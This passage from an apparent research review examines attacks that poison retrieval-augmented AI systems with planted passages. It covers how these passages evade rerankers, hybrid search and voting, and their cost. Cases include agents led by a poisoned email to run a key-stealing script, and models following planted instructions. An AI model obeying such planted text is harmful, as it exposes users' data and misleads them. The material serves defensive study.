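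where $c$ ranges over the chunks of document $D$. With chunks of 128 characters, the median document from the three existing attacks kept only 30% to 34% of its similarity. By their estimate, a chunk needs about 70% for a reranker to promote it reliably, and none of the existing attacks' documents reached that level.

But 128 characters is only about 20 words, a fifth of the chunk length that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020. With 512-character chunks, the median retention was about 70%. The main comparison probably used this larger size, because its success rates for CRCP match those reported for 512 characters. If so, splitting alone can't explain the collapse, and the reranker must have rejected many chunks that were still fairly similar to the query.

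CRCP is designed for both steps. GPT-4o writes a draft in which each part makes sense on its own, discusses the query and supports the false answer. A gradient search then swaps tokens to raise the retriever's similarity and the reranker's score across several chunk sizes, with a penalty if moving a chunk boundary changes the similarity. The median document kept 81% of its similarity with 128-character chunks and 95% with 512-character chunks. Embedding the whole document before splitting it, as some systems do, lowered CRCP's success rate by about ten percentage points at the smallest chunk size, but the rate stayed above 70%.

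Nie and colleagues describe these passages as highly fluent but report no perplexities or reader ratings. Their objective includes a "coherence" term, but this is the average similarity between each word's vector and the query's, so it rewards on-topic words whether or not they form a sentence. CRCP therefore shows that an attacker can plan for chunking and reranking, but not that readable text can survive them.

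The experiment also doesn't reliably show which step matters most. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, removing the reranker term lowered success from 92% to 56%, and removing the coherence term lowered it to 43%. Yet Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important and report a 19-point loss from removing coherence, when these figures give 49. Cutting the reranker term's weight to a quarter also lowered success more than removing the term did, which is hard to explain. The clearest result is that optimising for retrieval alone gave 14% success, about the same as PoisonedRAG.

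### Reranking a passage that was relevant to begin with

A reranker did much less to the attack in *SilentRetrieval*, which edits a genuine passage that already ranks first for the target query and adds a false sentence:

| System | Top five | Top ten | Answer-manipulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| With a reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Dense retrieval and word matching | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
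| Both, with a reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The answering model read the top five passages. In every row, the answer-manipulation rate is about three quarters of the top-five rate, so these defences seem to work by keeping the adversarial passage out of the top five. They don't seem to make a passage that gets through any less likely to change the answer.

The smaller loss makes sense, since most of the passage answers the query and a reranker cannot detect that the last sentence is false. Larger rerankers helped a little more, lowering the top-ten rate to between 68% and 69%, but they added 180 to 340 milliseconds per query instead of 120. The test did not include chunking. At about 100 tokens plus a sentence, the passage would fit into one chunk in many systems, but a badly placed boundary could cut off the false claim.

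An attacker who has a copy of the reranker can add its score to the objective. This raised the top-ten rate from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering about half of the drop caused by the reranker, while mean perplexity rose only from 32.4 to 34.8. Against word matching and reranking together, a similar change raised the rate from 67.3% to 71.6%. The attacker optimised against the same family of reranker that the defender used, and *SilentRetrieval* didn't test the adaptive attack on the larger rerankers.

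### Adding word matching

Hybrid search ranks passages by a mixture of embedding similarity and a word-matching score such as BM25. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and combined them as

$$\text{score}(q,p) = \alpha\, \hat v(q,p) + (1-\alpha)\, \hat b(q,p),$$

where $\hat v$ is the embedding score, $\hat b$ is the BM25 score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. A planted passage with a perfect embedding score but a word score of 0.1 gets 0.73. A genuine passage with scores of 0.85 and 0.6 gets 0.775 and outranks it.

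Thornton planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum. One document carried the payload, and the other linked it to harmless topics. The attack could change at most 15% of a document's tokens and had to keep its GPT-2 perplexity below 100. With dense retrieval alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts. With hybrid search, no attempt got both into the top five, even when word matching made up only 30% of the score.

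When the attacker optimised for both scores, hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 attempts. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44% because the attack also had to keep the documents out of the results for harmless queries. Without that requirement, every attempt would have succeeded. However, this test searched a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the documents had far fewer competitors than in the test where hybrid search stopped every attack.

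The collection matters here too. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid search returned every pair, although the attacker had optimised only for embeddings. Such a small sample probably contains few articles that share words with a question about security, whereas a security forum contains many such posts. The fall from 38% to zero may therefore be due as much to the forum as to hybrid search.

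In *SilentRetrieval*, word matching alone lowered the top-ten rate by only 5.4 points, probably because a passage that ranks first for a query tends to share words with it. Word matching should help even less against passages that copy the query. Hybrid search is most useful against text that matches the query only in the embedding space, which is more typical of gibberish than of readable prose.

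### Voting on the answer

A system can also limit the influence of each passage. In passage isolation, the model answers the query once from each retrieved passage, and the system returns the most common answer. *SilentRetrieval* tested this with and without the other defences:

| Defence | Answer-manipulation rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Vote over five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
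| Vote over ten passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Hybrid search, reranker, vote over five | 25.6% | 6× |
| Hybrid search, reranker, vote over ten | 21.3% | 11× |

A single planted passage contributes only one vote, so its answer should lose whenever two genuine passages lead the model to the same answer. The planted answer still won often, perhaps because many of the other passages didn't contain the correct answer or led the model to different answers.

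The defences may have worked better than these figures suggest. The strongest set lowered the rate to 21.3%, the same as the background rate for planted passages without the false claim, so the claim may have had almost no effect left. But voting could also lower the background rate, and the experiment did not test this.

An attacker could respond by planting more passages. With three passages per query and no defence, the top-ten rate rose to 94.3% and the answer-manipulation rate to 69.2%. Three passages out of five would form a majority, but *SilentRetrieval* didn't test them against voting.

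Rephrasing a question also weakens the attack. The false answer survived three rephrasings for 38.9% of queries, while about a third of the manipulated answers did not last. In a sample of 200 such failures, the most common cause (43.5%) was that the new wording changed which passages the retriever returned.

The answering models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024. Thornton tested newer models by placing the two planted documents directly in the prompt with five harmless ones, which skips retrieval. Across 15 scenarios, the attacker's instructions appeared in 47% of GPT-5.3's answers, 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 93% of Llama 4's. The test counted matching words, so it couldn't distinguish answers that followed the instructions from answers that quoted them as a warning. A language model acting as judge found safety violations in 7% of Claude's answers, 33% of GPT-5.3's and 93%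 of Llama 4's.

### Larger collections

A bigger collection contains more passages that could outrank the planted one. *SilentRetrieval* added Wikipedia passages to its test collection in stages:

| Passages in the collection | Top-ten rate | Answer-manipulation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
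| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 1,500 queries, with a margin of error of about two points. Making the collection 210 times larger reduced the attacker's retrieval by 12 points and influence over answers by 18 points. Influence probably fell more because the passages retrieved beside the planted one also became more relevant, which gave the model better evidence for the true answer.

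Chang and colleagues found no relation between collection size and attack success across 11 collections. Their short triggers worked about as well among the 5.4 million documents of FEVER as among the 36,000 of NFCorpus. A better predictor was the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted document must beat to enter the top five. This similarity averaged 0.64 on NFCorpus, where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

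These results are compatible. Adding passages to one collection makes an attack harder only to the extent that some of them are relevant to the target query. Between two collections, the difference in how well they cover their queries can matter far more than the difference in size. A small company archive with ten good documents on a question may resist an attack better than a huge archive with none.

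### When the attacker doesn't know the retriever

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can compute embeddings with the target's own model. The evidence about what happens otherwise seems contradictory. *SilentRetrieval* built its passages against Contriever and tested them on five other systems, where they reached the top ten for 64.7% of queries on average:

| System searched | Top-ten rate |
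|---|---|
| Contriever (the original target) | 84.6% |
| DPR | 72.8% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% |

The trigger-word passages that Zhang and colleagues built by adversarial decoding had a top-ten rate of 64% on Contriever but rarely worked on other retrievers.

The tasks are probably the reason. *SilentRetrieval* edits genuine passages, which any good retriever should already place near the queries they answer. The edits may matter only on Contriever, and on other retrievers the passages may rank highly because of their original text. A trigger-word passage has no such text to help it, so its rank depends on how much weight the particular model gives to the brand name and the words around it.

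A simple control would test this explanation by adding the false sentence to the genuine passage, without any token swaps, and searching for the result with the other five systems. *SilentRetrieval* reports this version's top-ten rate only for Contriever (38.2%), so it is unknown how much of the 64.7% comes from the optimisation.

Other experiments fit the same explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE passages transferred mainly between related models, such as E5 and Arctic, which its developers trained on top of E5. Transfer was weaker when the passages targeted a wide range of queries. Knowing the query is not enough to make an attack transfer, however. The triggers of Chang and colleagues each target one known query but have no relevant passage around them, and they transferred unevenly. Triggers built on one Qwen model worked well on others in the family, but those from the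 smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time on an OpenAI model. Triggers built on the OpenAI model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the models tested, with Contriever as the main exception.

An attacker can often find out or guess which embedding model a system uses. Many products use open models by default, and Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of one version of MiniLM by February 2025.

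### Tests on real software and collections

OpenWebUI, a chat program that answers questions from files the user has uploaded, is one such product. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept its default settings, which used MiniLM for retrieval, and chose GPT-4o mini to write the answers. The collection was the seven Harry Potter books. They took ten GASLITE passages already built from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, each with a payload calling him self-absorbed, and inserted them at random places in the first book. The program then split the books into chunks by its own rules, so a chunk often contained both a planted passage and part of the story.

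They asked 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. With the optimised passages, the payload was among the three retrieved chunks for 13 questions (65%), and 7 answers (35%) expressed a negative view of him. With the payload alone, the figures were 1 (5%) and 0. Because there were only 20 questions, the true rates with the optimised passages could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Some of the negative answers were hedged. One attributed the criticism to "the context provided" and added that opinions vary.

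The test shows that optimised passages can survive chunking they were not built for. Ben-Tov and Sharif used their ordinary passages, which have 100 tokens of near-gibberish after the payload, so the result may not extend to readable ones. The attacker would also need a way to alter a book before the user uploaded it.

In a second case study, they promoted an invented phone brand in MS MARCO, to which they had added 200 passages advertising real phones. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for shoppers' questions. Ten optimised versions did so for 76.2% of the questions not used to optimise them, slightly more often than the roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone. A language model wrote all the questions. The optimised passages had no fluency constraint either.

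Thornton used more readable documents in a collection of 156,777 pages of technical documentation from a network security company. The attack targeted questions about getting around a VPN, a firewall and the software that monitors individual computers. Documents optimised with the target's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three cases, while those optimised for another collection never appeared in the results.

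Thornton takes this as early evidence that attacks depend on the collection, but the failed documents had also been optimised for a different embedding model, which alone could explain the result. The successful documents discuss the subject of the target question in ordinary prose, so they might have ranked highly without optimisation. The study didn't test this possibility, and it measured retrieval but not answers.

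The most serious consequences appeared in tests on software agents. Chang and colleagues planted one email at a time in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and asked agents ten routine questions about the mailbox's contents. The planted email almost always reached the top five search results, even though the agents often reworded a question before searching. In 80% of trials on a system where several GPT-4o agents divide the work, the email led them to run a script that copied the user's private login keys.

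A single GPT-4o agent ran the script in only 2% to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that in the larger system, the agent that runs code trusts a script from a teammate and never sees the email it came from. System design therefore mattered far more than the retrieval method. Copying the question into the email also got it retrieved every time in this test and led to theft of the keys in 56% of trials. The optimised trigger made more difference when the payload was unlike the question. In a test with a self-spreading phishing message, copying the question put the email in GPT-4o's results only 56% of the time, while the trigger did so every time.

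These triggers are short but not fluent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test hybrid search or rerankers. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued in 2025 as CVE-2025-32711 that let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without any action by the user. EchoLeak shows that planted text can reach a deployed assistant, but they do not present it as a case of embedding optimisation, so it isn't evidence that attackers outside research use the methods described here.

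### What an attack costs to run

Computing time is unlikely to stop any of these attacks:

| Attack | Target | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | One query or a topic | About 53 minutes |
| *SilentRetrieval* | One query | 15 minutes |
| The same, adapted to a reranker | One query | 42 minutes |
| The same, adapted to hybrid search and a reranker | One query | 51 minutes |
| Ten-token triggers | One query | 1.6 to 7.6 minutes |
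| Adversarial decoding | A topic | Under 2 minutes |

Ben-Tov and Sharif used a consumer graphics card, while Chang and colleagues used an H100, a data-centre processor, so small differences in running time mean little. *SilentRetrieval* timed its own version of GASLITE at 18 minutes.

The attacker's total computing time depends more on the number of passages than on the time each one takes. Ten GASLITE passages for one topic take about nine hours, and the attacker can reuse them on other collections that use the same retriever. An attacker who targets 1,000 separate questions with the *SilentRetrieval* method needs 250 hours on one machine. Adapting each passage to hybrid search and a reranker would raise that to 850 hours.

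Chang and colleagues used commercial embedding services to build triggers, at a cost of $0.21 each with OpenAI's small embedding model and at most $0.76 each with a more expensive model from Alibaba. The search for each trigger can take up to 150,000 requests, most of them for slight variations on one text, and a provider could look for that pattern. ADMIT needs no such search and cost an average of 1.3 cents per successful passage.
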